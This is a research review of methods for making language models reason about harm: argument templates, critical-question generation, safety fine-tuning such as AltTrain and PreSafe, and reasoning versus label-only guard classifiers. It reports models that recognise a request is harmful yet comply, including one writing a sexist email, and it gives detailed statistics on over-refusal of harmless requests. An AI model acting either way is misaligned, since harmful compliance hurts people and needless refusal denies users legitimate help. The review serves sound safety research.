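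Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.65, when given two examples and a plain description of each scheme. Without examples or descriptions, it scored 0.56. The smallest models did far worse, and Llama 3.2 never scored above 0.26. An older, much simpler language model trained specifically for this task had already scored 0.63.

Models scored far higher on arguments written by other models than on arguments written by people. On the four schemes that both datasets contained, the best F1 was 1.00 for machine-written arguments and 0.72 for human ones. The machine-written arguments label their premises and conclusions, and they often contain words from the scheme's name, such as "is an expert in". A model that fills in a template writes in much the same style, so it could classify its own arguments correctly and still misclassify a user's.

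The models most often mislabelled arguments from cause to effect, classifying them as arguments from consequences or from example. They also mislabelled arguments from expert opinion. For instance, "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO" cites an authority but also implies that masks have good consequences. People find such cases hard too, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that the schemes overlap. A safety template with fixed fields avoids this problem because its designer chooses the schemes in advance.

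### Can models ask good critical questions?

Fixed questions can miss what is unusual about a case, so a designer may want the model to add its own. Models were poor at this in 2024. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) collected 495 questions that two open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, had written about political debates. Only 28% were both relevant to the text and able to weaken one of its arguments.

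Some of the bad questions introduced new topics, and some challenged claims that the speaker had not made. Others, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?", would fit any argument. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt raised the share of these generic questions from 3% to 12% for Llama 2 and from zero to a third for Zephyr.

The larger benchmark that Calvo Figueras and Agerri published in 2025 contains 4,976 questions about 220 texts. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. Eleven models each wrote three questions for each of 34 test texts. The share of useful questions ranged from 42% for a small DeepSeek model to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are probably slightly low, because a new question that matched none of the labelled ones counted as not useful.

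Half of the questions from two Qwen models followed two patterns, one of which was to ask what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude relied on a similar pattern but got better results because it was better at choosing which claim to question. A standard question can be useful if the model applies it to the weak point of an argument. In the medicine box example, "What is the evidence that her father has dementia?" would be less useful than "What is the evidence that she may open the box?"

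Thirteen teams then competed to build the best question-writing system, and *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The winning system wrote useful questions 67.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the better of the organisers' two simple baselines. Three of the top four teams told their models which argumentation schemes each text used. Two other teams tried this but dropped it because it helped too little, and one of them found that it made the questions rigid. The winners used schemes for only half of their candidate questions, to keep the questions varied.

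The systems had particular trouble when the text left something out. In one short passage, Hillary Clinton talks about a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing detail. The daughter's message does not name the medicines, so a model could make the same mistake by asking why she needs her father's opioids.

Written lists and models tend to produce different objections. In the 2024 study, 18% of the questions from Walton's lists were about possible exceptions, compared with 3% of the valid questions from models. Questions about what a term meant were common from the models but absent from the lists. Since many safety judgments depend on exceptions, a designer has reason to keep a written list even when the model can add to it.

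### When a model questions itself

In Critical-Questions-of-Thought, the same model writes the plan and answers the questions about it. If it wrongly treats a premise as an accepted fact, it will probably repeat the mistake when it checks whether accepted facts support that premise.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the chance that a new plan is right, *a* the chance that a right plan passes the questions, and *b* the chance that a wrong plan passes. Suppose the model keeps drafting independent plans until one passes. The chance that the passing plan is right is then

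*ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)*

If right and wrong plans pass equally often (*a = b*), this reduces to *c*, and the questions don't help, however many times the model tries. Suppose 70% of a model's plans are right and 90% of those pass. If 30% of its wrong plans also pass, the final plan is right about 88% of the time. If 80% of them pass, because the model repeats its own mistakes, that falls to about 72%. If the model never drafts a right plan, *c* is zero and the questions can't help.

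An independent questioner can help by lowering *b* if it does not share the planner's mistakes. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, their winning entry in the competition. They had Llama 3.1 8B write eight critical questions about each text and a second model, the judge, choose the best three. Of all the questions Llama wrote, 53.2% were useful. When Llama was also the judge, 53.2% of the questions it chose were useful, so its selection added nothing. With each of three other small models as judge, the share rose to between 56.8% and 57.6%.

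The difference is small, and it is in the quality of the questions, not the accuracy of the reasoning. Having a different model choose among the questions may also matter less than having a capable model write them. The winning entry used GPT-4o for both tasks, and it did better than an entry in which Llama wrote the questions and GPT-4o chose among them.

Even an independent model struggles to judge which questions are useful. In another test by Favero and colleagues, randomly chosen questions were useful 55.9% of the time, and questions chosen by an independent judge were useful 59.3% of the time. A perfect judge could have reached 93.5%, so good questions were nearly always available, but the judge often didn't choose them. Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked several models to label questions as useful or not, and the models' agreement with human labels was barely better than chance.

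*Webis at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) reports that ranking critical questions with a small model trained for the task improved on the unranked output. In another entry to the CQs-Gen 2025 competition, two models debated each question's usefulness and a third decided. The debaters failed to maintain their positions, and a single model did better.

A second model reading the daughter's message would have no more information than the first. It might flag the first model's assumption that she is allowed to open the box, but it could not check whether she is. Some questions need an outside source. *Foundation of Intelligence* describes a method called CRITIC, in which a model uses external tools to check and correct its work. For example, a tool could look up whether a pharmacy is open tonight, which would answer the question about alternatives.

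### Does a required format lower accuracy?

A template also requires the model to write in a certain format, often JSON, a notation that lets software read each field separately. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the "format tax", which is a model's performance when it answers freely minus its performance when it must use the format. They tested ten models with four formats on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing.

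Requiring a format could lower accuracy in two ways. The instruction to use the format may distract the model, or the software may interfere by blocking any output that would break the format. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the same instruction with and without the blocking. The instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6 points.

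Most of the loss disappeared when a model could reason freely first and format its answer afterwards. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no average loss from the instruction even without this separation. Blocking could still lower scores sharply in particular cases. It lowered the mathematics score of one of the three, GPT-5.4-nano, by 59 points in XML, another notation for software, although the same model did slightly better than usual with JSON.

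*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) helps show which part of the requirement lowers accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini only had to produce valid JSON, its accuracy on hard maths problems was 9 points lower than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which could be due to chance. When it had to fill in an elaborate JSON structure, its accuracy fell by 26 points, to 34%. Accuracy was lowest, at 10%, when the model had to answer by calling a software function. It then wrote only the values the function needed, with no reasoning before them. JSON's punctuation seems to matter much less than how much the model must fit into the structure and whether it can reason before answering.

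The steps a template requires can themselves affect how a model reasons. Senatorov and colleagues trained four small models to write each solution as a graph, in which every node is a quantity or an operation and software computes the answer. This changes how the model solves the problem as well as how it writes the solution. On the altered school maths problems, the graph method got 35% right on average, compared with 24% for models trained on ordinary written reasoning. On a set of competition problems, however, it got 19%, compared with 61% for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason freely.

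Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the free-form models had partly memorised the competition problems, which would exaggerate the gap. They also say that graphs suit arithmetic and proofs better than open-ended, qualitative questions. Most safety judgments are open-ended and qualitative. Their method and the methods that teach a model fixed steps for safety all rely on training, so the results may not carry over to a template given only in a prompt.

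None of these experiments tested a complete argument template. Castagna and colleagues required certain steps without a strict notation, and Lee and colleagues required a notation but left the steps open. A designer could separate the two effects by testing a model on the same safety cases with free reasoning, with the template's steps in ordinary prose, and with the same steps in JSON. Comparing the first two results would show the effect of the steps, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the notation.

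Until someone runs that test, the safest design is probably to let the model reason freely and fill in the template afterwards. This protects accuracy but makes the template a less reliable record of the decision, because a model that has already decided to refuse the daughter can fill in every field to suit the refusal.

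## Does training a model to assess harm first make it safer?

A developer can also train a model to assess harm near the start of its reasoning trace, before it works on an answer, instead of relying on it to obey a prompt. Most tests of this idea have used small open-weight models. They show large gains in safety, but often with more over-refusal, and the assessment itself explains only part of the safety gains.

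### Models that recognise harm and comply anyway

Reasoning models often comply with harmful requests that ordinary chat models refuse. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is because reasoning models fail to notice the harm, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The researchers wrote the opening of each reasoning trace, stopped just before the model would call the request "benign" or "harmful", and measured the probability of each of those two words. By this measure, seven reasoning models distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Ordinary chat models did too, but only the reasoning models then complied with harmful requests at a high rate.

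A model could rank every request correctly by harmfulness and still give "benign" the higher probability for all of them, so ranking requests is easier than deciding which are harmful. But some traces show that the model recognised the harm and complied anyway. When In and colleagues instructed models to first consider whether a request was harmful, and to refuse if it was, the models still gave harmful answers at a substantial rate. One model, asked for a sexist email about a colleague, wrote that this would be unethical, noted that the user had asked for it, and produced the email.

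In and colleagues blame the reasoning traces these models learned from. Traces for mathematics and coding usually restate the problem and then solve it, so a model trained on them may treat a harmful request as another problem to solve.

### How AltTrain works

Their method, AltTrain, adds an assessment between those two steps. Each training trace has three parts:

1. **Problem understanding.** The first sentence of a trace by DeepSeek-R1, which restates the request.
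2. **Harm assessment.** One sentence, written by GPT-4o, that gives a judgment and a reason, such as "I think this instruction is harmful because...".
3. **Conditional reasoning.** For a harmful request, a fixed sentence saying that no further consideration is necessary. For a harmless one, the rest of R1's trace, followed by the answer.

About 900 of the 1,000 training requests are harmful and 100 are harmless. In and colleagues used them to fine-tune several models. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired output, and it took about an hour on one graphics card for a model with 8 billion parameters (8B).

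For the daughter's message about the medicine box, such a trace would restate her question, give one reason it is harmless, and then plan the answer. A reviewer could see the judgment and the reason, but not who might be hurt or what the model had assumed about the lock. AltTrain therefore tests only one field of an argument template.

The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over six test sets. Four of these used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers also measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and reasoning ability on three mathematics tests and one coding test.

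They compared AltTrain with three other kinds of training data. SafeChain consists of R1's own traces, filtered by a guard model. STAR-1 has 1,000 carefully selected examples that reason about safety policies. The stock-refusal data replaces the whole trace with a line such as "I should not answer this question". The table gives percentages for two models that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's outputs:

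| Safety training | 7B: harmful compliance | 7B: over-refusal | 7B: reasoning | 8B: harmful compliance | 8B: over-refusal | 8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 0 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 58.1 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 70.3 | 0.8 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
| STAR-1 | 21.3 | 30.0 | 71.2 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 56.0 |
| Stock refusal | 6.8 | 29.2 | 55.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 54.1 |
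| AltTrain | 14.3 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 59.8 |

On the 8B model, AltTrain cut harmful compliance from 83.5% to 4.8%, but over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 14%. It reduced harmful compliance more than any other method tested on that model. Only SafeChain refused fewer harmless requests, and it barely improved safety. On the 7B model, AltTrain cut harmful compliance to 14.3%, but over-refusal rose to nearly a third.

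These averages include weaker results on harder tests. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, the 7B AltTrain model still complied with 36.8% of requests and the 8B model with 21.2%. Another test by In and colleagues used ten harmful tasks in conversations that begin innocently and escalate. AltTrain complied less often than STAR-1 on average across four model sizes, but it complied with one task on the 7B model and two on the 8B, while STAR-1 complied with none on either.

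### The mix of training examples

With 3,000 training examples instead of 1,000, over-refusal fell to 2.4% on both models, and harmful compliance was 10.4% on the 7B model and 4.7% on the 8B model. According to In and colleagues, a wider range of examples may help the model judge harm more accurately.

The mix of harmful and harmless examples had an even larger effect. With no harmless examples in the smaller set, both models refused about 84% of XSTest's harmless requests. With 500 harmless examples instead of 100, over-refusal almost disappeared, but harmful compliance rose to 73.4% on the 7B model and 73.8% on the 8B, leaving both nearly as unsafe as before the training. Every training trace still included a harm assessment, so the three-part structure does not make a model safe by itself.

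### Is the structure the cause?

In and colleagues tested their explanation by removing each part of the trace in turn, and by rewording the fixed sentence that ends the traces for harmful requests. The figures are again percentages:

| Version of AltTrain | 7B: harmful compliance | 7B: over-refusal | 7B: reasoning | 8B: harmful compliance | 8B: over-refusal | 8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
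| Complete | 14.3 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 59.8 |
| No problem understanding | 1.7 | 20.4 | 70.5 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 56.3 |
| No harm assessment | 31.5 | 18.8 | 71.5 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 59.4 |
| No conditional reasoning | 8.5 | 45.2 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 59.3 |
| Fixed sentence reworded | 12.5 | 20.4 | 68.3 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 59.9 |

The table supports the claim that the harm assessment helps. Without it, harmful compliance more than doubled on the 7B model and more than tripled on the 8B. But compared with the untrained models, the version without the assessment still achieved about three quarters of the full version's reduction in harmful compliance on the 7B model and 86% on the 8B, so most of the gain came from something else in the training. The most likely source is the 900 examples in which the trace stops instead of solving the problem.

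The table does not support In and colleagues' conclusion that every step is essential. Removing the problem-understanding step made both models safer. The 7B model also refused fewer harmless requests and reasoned slightly better, so it improved on every measure. The 8B model lost 3.5 points of reasoning ability, which is the only evidence in the table that the step is useful.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. Rewording one sentence, which should hardly matter, lowered the 7B model's over-refusal by 11 points, so smaller differences in over-refusal are weak evidence about which step caused them. The rewording changed harmful compliance by less than two points, so the much larger effect of removing the assessment on harmful compliance is probably real.

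The stock-refusal data is a harder test of the structural explanation because it trains models to refuse without assessing harm. At 7B, the model trained on it was safer than the AltTrain model, with 6.8% harmful compliance against 14.3%, and over-refusal was about the same. But its reasoning score fell by 17 points, mostly because accuracy on the coding test dropped from 77.4% to 31.1%. AltTrain was safer at the other four model sizes, and the reasoning loss from stock refusals almost disappeared on the largest model (32B). For small models, the structure seems to protect reasoning ability more clearly than it improves safety.

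Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) found in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* that training on stock refusals can fail completely. They fine-tuned four models, including the same 7B and 8B ones, on 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. In one version, an empty reasoning trace and a stock refusal followed each harmful request. The 7B model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of test requests both before and after this training. The 8B model's rate fell from 60% to 34.7%. Only Qwen3-14B became very safe, and its score on a coding test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

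The two studies' results may differ because of where the refusal appears in the training data. The control used by In and colleagues puts the refusal inside the reasoning trace, so the model learns to stop reasoning. A model trained on empty traces may still start to reason when it meets a new request, and it hasn't been trained to refuse once it has started. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also used different training requests.

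### Fixed or free assessments?

Zhang and colleagues also compared a fixed form of assessment with two free ones. In the fixed form, the model answers yes or no to each of eight categories of harm, such as privacy and self-harm, before it decides. One free form is a short paragraph about the request's safety. The other is a long reasoning trace by DeepSeek-R1, which was instructed to look for risks and to refuse firmly when it found one.

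The fixed form, the short paragraph and the long trace worked about equally well. Averaged over the four models, harmful answers fell from 59% to 4% with the fixed form, 7% with the short paragraph and 6% with the long trace. Over-refusal rose from 2% to 9%, 7% and 8%, respectively. The harmful test set had only 50 questions, each tried in three ways, so these differences are too small to favor one format over another. A developer who chose the fixed form because reviewers can read it more easily would not have given up any safety here.

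Long traces give a model more room to hesitate than a short checklist does. Zhang and colleagues first trained the models on R1's safe responses without special instructions, and this helped much less. Many of the traces firmly rejected the harmful request in a jailbreak but hesitated over the harmless-looking framing around it, such as a role the user wanted the model to play. A guard model did not filter these traces out, because nothing in them was harmful. Removing them along with other flawed traces cut harmful answers on the 7B model from 45% to 21%, while removing only the other flawed traces made no difference.

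The eight categories come from an earlier method, Safety Chain-of-Thought, described in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues trained two chat models to respond to a harmful request by summarizing what the user wants, explaining which harm categories the request falls under, and then refusing. The summary is meant to keep the model's attention on the request itself when a jailbreak surrounds it with distractions. The models were also trained to write the same analysis before answering harmless requests, so that they would not learn to associate the analysis with refusal. Yang and colleagues report that almost none of 26 kinds of attack succeeded.

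### Reasoning about policies and draft answers

Training a model to reason about safety before it answers goes back at least to OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024), which teaches a model to reason explicitly about the developer's safety policies. In an argument template, the policy is the rule, and the model's reasoning trace is the explanation of how the rule applies to the request. STAR-1 brought this approach to open-weight reasoning models.

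A method called Answer-Then-Check has the model assess its own draft as well as the request. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, argue that a jailbreak can hide the harmful purpose of a request, but that the purpose usually becomes obvious once the model starts to answer. Their models summarise the answer they would give, check the summary against safety policies, and then write either the full answer or a refusal. The user sees only this last part.

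For the medicine box, the summary might be that a locksmith can often open small locks and that a pharmacist may be able to supply a dose tonight. The model could then judge this advice instead of guessing what a request about a locked box might lead to. This makes it easier to fill in the template's field for what the answer adds to freely available information.

Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 such examples and tested it on harmful requests, both plain and with seven kinds of jailbreak. The share of safe responses rose from 50% to 90%. Over-refusal fell from 6.7% to 5.0%, and general ability fell from 61.9% to 59.8%. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, 99% of responses were safe and over-refusal fell to 3.2%. The same guard model supplied the rewards and judged safety in these tests, but two other judges gave similarly high scores.

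The reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for keeping the draft itself safe. This lets a developer show the draft to users, but it removes some of the reason for writing a draft, since the check is supposed to work by exposing harm in it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model no longer planning harmful answers rather than from better checking.

Another comparison provides better evidence for the format. Cao and colleagues trained a model on 63,000 of their examples, all built from WildJailbreak data. It resisted several kinds of jailbreak better than a model trained on 262,000 ordinary responses from the same source. They also found that 500 examples worked nearly as well as the full set.

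Answer-Then-Check's developers built their own version of deliberative alignment for comparison, because OpenAI's training data is not public. On two sets of jailbreaks, 90% of this version's responses were safe, compared with 93% for Answer-Then-Check without reinforcement learning. Over-refusal was about 7% for both. This does not show that checking a draft is better than reasoning about policy, because the difference is small and the developers of one method built the version of the other.

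More than half of the examples in Cao and colleagues' training set are harmless, whereas AltTrain lost nearly all its safety gain with 500 harmless examples. Many of Cao and colleagues' harmless examples imitate jailbreaks, so the model had to learn a finer distinction. They also started from chat models rather than reasoning models. Either difference could explain why their method tolerates a more balanced mix of harmful and harmless examples.

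### A fuller set of fields

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the training format closest to a complete argument template. A model writes a document about each request with seven fields: the task, the core goal, relevant knowledge, key constraints, possible consequences, the best feasible path, and how to verify the claims. The fields are the same for a mathematics problem and an attempt to steal passwords. For the password request, the consequences field lists the loss of privacy, and the best path might be to help the user recover their own account. The model then writes a trace that draws on the document.

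Zhao and colleagues trained models on this material after general training on text and before the training that turns a model into an assistant. On Qwen3-4B, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 34.1% to 6.6%, and the average score on general tests rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. Removing the parts about intent, knowledge or consequences made the model less safe and less capable. Removing the parts about knowledge or consequences lowered general ability by more than ten points.

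The timing of the training also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues used the same traces for ordinary fine-tuning, 22.8% of attacks succeeded, the same as after fine-tuning on other reasoning data. When they used the traces in the earlier stage, 7.5% succeeded. AltTrain shows that fine-tuning on structured traces can work, so timing isn't always decisive. But the same content in the same order made one model much safer and had no effect on the safety of another, which is further evidence that structure isn't the whole cause.

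### A decision before the trace

A model can also become safer without writing an assessment. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models handled harmful requests well with the reasoning trace switched off, but badly with it on. Their method, PreSafe, therefore tries to get the model to make the safety decision before the trace begins.

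In one method, researchers first train a small classifier to predict which requests a safe model would refuse. While fine-tuning the reasoning model, they add a layer that learns to predict the classifier's output from the model's internal state just before the reasoning trace begins. This pushes the model to represent the danger of a request early. They remove the layer after training, and the model tends to refuse harmful requests immediately and reason as usual about harmless ones.

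On the 7B model that In and colleagues also used, harmful compliance fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on one test set and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak. Fine-tuning without the extra layer lowered the WildJailbreak figure only to 53.6%, so examples of immediate refusal were not enough. Reasoning ability hardly changed. Over-refusal rose from 4.0% to 11.4% on the 7B model and from 4.4% to 7.0% on the 8B model. The models were refusing everyday instructions, which is more troubling than refusing XSTest requests, which are meant to sound dangerous.

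PreSafe and AltTrain can't be ranked from these figures. The same untrained 7B model complied with 91.6% of harmful WildJailbreak requests when tested by In and colleagues, but 64.4% when tested by Chen and colleagues, so their tests or judges must differ considerably. PreSafe does show that a model can be made safer without writing an assessment. A developer who chooses it gets a safer model, but the reviewer has nothing to read when the model refuses the daughter's request.

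### How fixed phrases cause over-refusal

Over-refusal may come partly from the wording of the training examples. A typical refusal opens with a statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," followed by a rationale that explains the danger. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 256 responses to harmful requests, changing the form of the responses but not the requests. A model trained only on rationales never learns to write the opening statement. Asked how to blow up a house, it explains that this is illegal and dangerous, which counts as a refusal because it gives no help.

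The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful:

| Training response | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then rationale | 2% and 2% | 55% and 55% |
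| Rationale only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Training only on rationales greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model slightly less safe on one of the harmful sets. Models trained with and without the refusal statement were about equally safe on four tests that included jailbreaks.

A fixed opening seems to teach the model to connect refusal with single words in the request. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the opening only to training responses about requests that contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". The model then refused more harmless requests with that word, such as questions about taking photographs, while its behaviour on most other requests changed little.

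The polite opening "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage as the refusal, although it has nothing to do with safety. Every template contains repeated phrases, so training a model on one could cause the same problem. Using the same phrases for harmless requests, as Yang and colleagues did, may reduce the problem by breaking the link between the phrases and refusal. The last row of the table is also evidence for using specific entries. "Opening this box could expose the father to a second dose" should teach a model more than "this request could cause harm".

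Kim and Kim's models did not write reasoning traces, so their result concerns the justification given to the user. Nobody seems to have tested whether fixed phrases inside a trace cause as much over-refusal.

### Harm that the model must infer

All of these methods were designed mainly for requests whose harmful aim is in the message itself, even if a jailbreak disguises it. A model reading a long document may have to infer the aim from details in different places. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) compared how models respond to the same harmful aims when a text states them outright and when the model must infer them. Across 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 95% of responses were safe when a long text stated the aim, but 40% to 45% were safe when the models had to infer it.

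Safety training helped with inferred aims but did not solve the problem. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of the 7B model from the earlier studies, one trained with STAR-1 and the other with a method called SafePATH:

| Version of the 7B model | Unsafe responses, aim stated | Unsafe responses, aim inferred | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
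| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |
| SafePATH | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |

Neither version gave an unsafe response when the text stated the harmful aim, so testing only such requests would have made both look completely safe. But when the STAR-1 model had to infer the aim, 45% of its responses were unsafe. It also refused more than a third of the harmless requests on XSTest. The true failure rates may be higher, since Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful aim.

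When Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful aims with harmless ones, GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, inferred the aim correctly at least 95% of the time, so the difficulty of the texts does not explain the models' failures. Its traces suggest that it usually worked out the harmful aim without recognising it as harmful. AltTrain was built to fix a different problem, in which the model recognises the harm and complies anyway.

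More reasoning reduced these failures. At low reasoning effort, GPT-oss-20b missed the harm and responded unsafely 73% of the time, compared with 13% at high effort. Another 10% of its high-effort responses included a warning but gave the harmful help anyway. On the longest texts, a larger version of the model responded safely 12% of the time at low effort and 63% at high effort.

When the aim of a request is spread across a long text, an assessment written at the start of the trace may come too early, because the model has not yet worked out what it is being asked to do. Answer-Then-Check could work better, since drafting an answer would bring the scattered details together before the check. However, Cao and colleagues tested it against jailbreaks, not on requests of this kind.

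## Do safety classifiers need to give reasons?

Developers can train a guard model to write out its assessment of harm, just as they can train an assistant to do so. A label-only guard reads a message and returns only a verdict, such as "harmful", while a reasoning guard writes out its reasoning first. Writing the reasoning slows down every check, so it matters whether it improves the verdicts. On standard tests it seems to add little or nothing, but it can help when a guard has to apply an unfamiliar policy.

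### How a reasoning guard works

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a safety classifier that gives reasons, using about 127,000 labelled examples. They gave GPT-4o each user message, the assistant's response and the correct labels, and had it write the reasoning steps leading to those labels, usually three or four per example. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write such steps before judging whether the message is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

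A second training stage focuses on hard cases. The model answers each example several times, and the researchers keep the examples it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then train it to prefer the right answers, giving more weight to examples it got wrong more often.

For the daughter's message about the medicine box, GuardReasoner might write that she wants to open a locked box, that she gives a caring reason, and that nothing suggests theft. It would then label the message harmless.

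Liu and colleagues credit the reasoning data with a gain of 6 to 16 points in F1, depending on model size. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed harm and false alarms. But the label-only guards in this comparison performed suspiciously badly, and a weak comparison guard would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. The 8B guard scored lower than the 1B guard, and its F1 for detecting refusals was 57, compared with 88 when the researchers trained it on only one of the four source datasets.

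### The same guard without its reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran a cleaner comparison with GuardReasoner's training corpus. Na trained two versions of one base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same examples and schedule. One learned to write the reasoning and then the verdicts, while the other learned to write only the verdicts. Na trained each version three times and averaged F1 over the three kinds of verdict, using 13 public test sets. Na repeated the comparison with T5, an older and smaller model, and also trained an encoder, which reads the whole input at once and outputs scores instead of text.

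| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (encoder) | 395 million | Not applicable | 82.90 |

The two Llama scores differ by less than the normal variation between training runs. T5 scored 7 points higher without reasoning, but Na suspects that T5 has particular trouble generating long outputs and doesn't base the argument on this result.

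Na's trained encoder, LeanGuard, scored slightly higher than the released versions of GuardReasoner with 1 billion parameters (82.05) and 3 billion (82.50), which had received the full two-stage training. LeanGuard also has a different design and newer pretraining, so its score shows that a small label-only guard can be good enough, but doesn't show that removing the reasoning helped. Na says the finding also holds on a fixed base model at 3 billion parameters, but at that size the paper only compares GuardReasoner with LeanGuard.

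### Does the guard decide before it reasons?

Na suggests that reasoning makes no difference because the guard's verdict is already fixed when it writes a justification. When Na had the reasoning guard generate new reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on 5.08% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar test on a guard for text and images, in which new reasoning changed 2.5% of the verdicts on text. Longer reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct verdict.

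Stable verdicts are weak evidence that a classifier's reasoning only justifies the verdict rather than producing it. Someone who multiplies two numbers on paper five times should get the same answer each time, even though the written steps produce that answer.

Na also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the verdict from the model's hidden state at the end of the reasoning, and then applied it to earlier points. Hidden states are the internal values the model computes as it writes. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both early and late. The information behind the verdict therefore seems to be present early, but the model might still have used the later reasoning to reach its decision.

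Reasoning can change a verdict for the worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) interrupted a Llama model after each token (a word or part of a word) of its reasoning and measured how likely it was to answer "unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. It also rose on average across the messages that models wrongly flagged, but some rise is expected because the researchers selected these messages by their final verdict. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

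### False alarms

Most messages to an assistant are harmless, so a guard that flags even a small share of them will block many users. Developers can reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold probability of harm for flagging a message, but the guard will then miss more harmful messages. Na set this threshold so that each guard flagged 1% of harmless inputs. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

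Chegini and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap in the same direction between two guards built on the same Llama 8B model. At a 1% false alarm rate, the guard without reasoning caught 40.0% of harmful inputs, while the one with reasoning caught 13.8%. Reasoning improved accuracy at the ordinary threshold but pushed the model's probabilities close to 0 or 1. Many mistakes then looked as certain as correct verdicts, so raising the threshold could not separate them. Averaging the scores from the two modes recovered the strengths of both.

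Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages are harmful. At the ordinary threshold, Chegini and colleagues' reasoning guard would catch about 77 of them but also flag about 1,500 harmless messages. At the stricter threshold, each guard would flag 99 harmless messages, but the reasoning guard would catch 14 harmful ones while the guard without reasoning would catch 40.

Na also argues that a reasoning guard is no more robust to mislabelled training data. LeanGuard lost only 0.8 F1 points for every 10% of its training labels that Na corrupted. But Na did not train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so the experiment doesn't support the comparison.

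### How much does reasoning cost?

Na estimates that GuardReasoner needs about 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard. The estimate accounts for the length of GuardReasoner's reasoning and its larger model, but it also assumes that the guard reprocesses the whole message for every token it writes. Software for running models normally stores earlier results to avoid this, so the true ratio is probably much lower.

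Measured times vary with how the guard runs. Liu and colleagues' 8B guard wrote 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for the label-only version, but took only 2.6 times as long because the software handled many queries together. A single user has to wait longer. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) ran the same guard on one message at a time, and it took about four seconds.

### How far the result extends

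Na's controlled comparison covers one corpus and small models, and larger models may make better use of reasoning. The tests may also be too easy. A single number computed from the encoder's internal state separated harmful from harmless inputs fairly well, and the encoder needed only the first 512 tokens of each input to match GuardReasoner's 1B version. Na accepts that reasoning might help with policies that require several steps or combine several rules.

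The training data may also explain the result. GPT-4o was given the correct labels when it wrote GuardReasoner's examples, so the guard learned from reasoning that justified a known answer. It had little chance to learn to notice and correct a wrong initial judgment. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for a guard that handles text, images, video and audio.

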